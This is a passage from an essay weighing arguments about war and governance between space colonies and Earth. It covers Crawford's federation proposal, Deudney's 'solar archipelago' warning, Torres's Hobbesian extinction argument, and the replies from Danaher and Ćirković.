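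Other forum members were unconvinced. One, kbd512, replied that no Mars colony would be independent of anything for several lifetimes, and that the country that founded it would provide its armed forces. Terraformer objected that forbidding secession was likely to cause the wars that louis wanted to avoid. The agreement would also have the weakness that Fearon describes, this time on Earth's side. A later government could decide that the colony had become too valuable to lose, and nobody could make that government keep its predecessor's promise.

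Crawford proposes a federation as the missing enforcer. *Interplanetary federalism* (Crawford, 2015) argues that only a federation could protect the colonies' diversity, reduce the risk of war and safeguard individual rights at the same time. Each colony would run its own affairs, and the federal government would handle only what the colonies couldn't settle locally. In 2022, Crawford added that federations can grow. Hawaii joined the United States in 1959, and he thinks the same federal institutions could as easily have admitted a colony on Mars.

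Crawford would start with the United Nations, perhaps by giving its disused Trusteeship Council responsibility for space, or by creating a world space agency. A world government might follow over the next century as people came to identify with the whole planet, and it could then expand to include settlements. He admits that this is a long way off and that American federalism failed to prevent the Civil War, but he cites an argument that the states would have fought many more wars without it.

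Deudney rejected a similar union as impractical, partly because attempts to federate the British Empire had failed. Crawford calls the comparison rather forced, but it seems a fair warning because the self-governing colonies, like the settlements Crawford has in mind, were far apart and valued their independence.

Population would be another obstacle. If everyone's vote counted equally, a city of 50,000 would have one vote for every 160,000 on Earth. The United States protects its small states by giving every state two senators, although California has nearly 70 times Wyoming's population. Giving the city similar protection would require Earth's voters to accept an imbalance more than 2,000 times as great. Even then, the federation's forces would probably come almost entirely from Earth, and the settlers would have to trust them to act against the power that supplied them.

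### Would expansion itself cause the wars?

Deudney thinks all these arrangements come too late, because the danger lies in settling space at all. In the 2016 interview, he predicts a "solar archipelago" of inhabited worlds, each as separate as Earth's peoples were before ocean travel connected them. They would have no common government, and their ordinary industrial technology would be capable of more violence than nuclear weapons. Earth would be at a disadvantage, and to protect itself it would have to unite and build an enormous system of weapons in the space around it.

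Deudney fears that the government running that system would be harsh. An outside enemy is one of the few things that could unite the whole Earth, and he expects the union to concentrate power instead of sharing it. Settlers who built weapons to deter one power might unite all the others behind it and lose every country that could have supplied or protected them.

Globus doubts that threats from outside make governments totalitarian. He points out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were in no greater danger than Britain, France or Switzerland, and that North and South Korea faced similar circumstances but developed very differently. Crawford takes the fear more seriously, and quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that people in constant danger become willing to be less free. He proposes bringing every colony into the federation from the start, so that none becomes an outside enemy. Bowen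 thinks Deudney's argument is logically sound but too pessimistic about human extinction, and finds tyranny in space all too plausible.

The philosopher Phil Torres takes Deudney's argument further, writing in *Nautilus* in 2018 that colonising space could make human extinction more likely. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the reasoning in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). Hobbes thought that people without a government fight over resources, out of fear, and for reputation, and that only a powerful state can stop them. Torres argues that no such state could govern space, because colonies would be too far apart and might evolve into different species. Torres also argues that deterrence would fail, because each colony would suspect the others of having weapons it couldn't survive. Trade and democracy help to keep the peace on Earth, but Torres sees no guarantee that colonies would trade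 with each other or be democracies.

Danaher replies that Torres shows only that such a war is possible. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate would have little to fight about, so isolation might make war less likely. This argument is persuasive for colonies around different stars but less so for the Moon or Mars, where settlers would probably trade with Earth, owe it money and often argue with it.

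The astronomer Milan Ćirković answers Torres more sharply in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He accuses Torres of treating Mars and distant galaxies as if they posed the same problem. Messages within the Solar System take minutes or hours, which he considers trivial. Messages to nearby stars would take years, which he thinks is comparable to the delays in ancient empires. He argues that only delays of thousands of years or more would have the effects Torres describes. He calls the idea that a colony on Mars would lead to a new species and deadly conflict "unsupported, counterintuitive, and, frankly, naïve".

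Ćirković also doubts that wars between stars would be worth fighting. The defenders would be close to their supplies and could destroy whatever the invaders had come to steal, while billions of other stars would be undefended. He dismisses weapons that could destroy a galaxy, calculating that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would require converting the mass of more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. He also argues that people on Earth will become more diverse whether or not they settle space, and that enemies on Earth can reach each other far more easily. If diversity inevitably led to war, governments would have to suppress it on Earth as well. He finds that conclusion repugnant because many of history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity.

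Ćirković's point about delays is right for messages but not for soldiers or supplies. He says that the defenders' advantage might disappear if the attacker had vastly better technology, and thinks such a gap almost impossible between two groups of humans. But a settlement with the same technology as Earth might still have far less industry.
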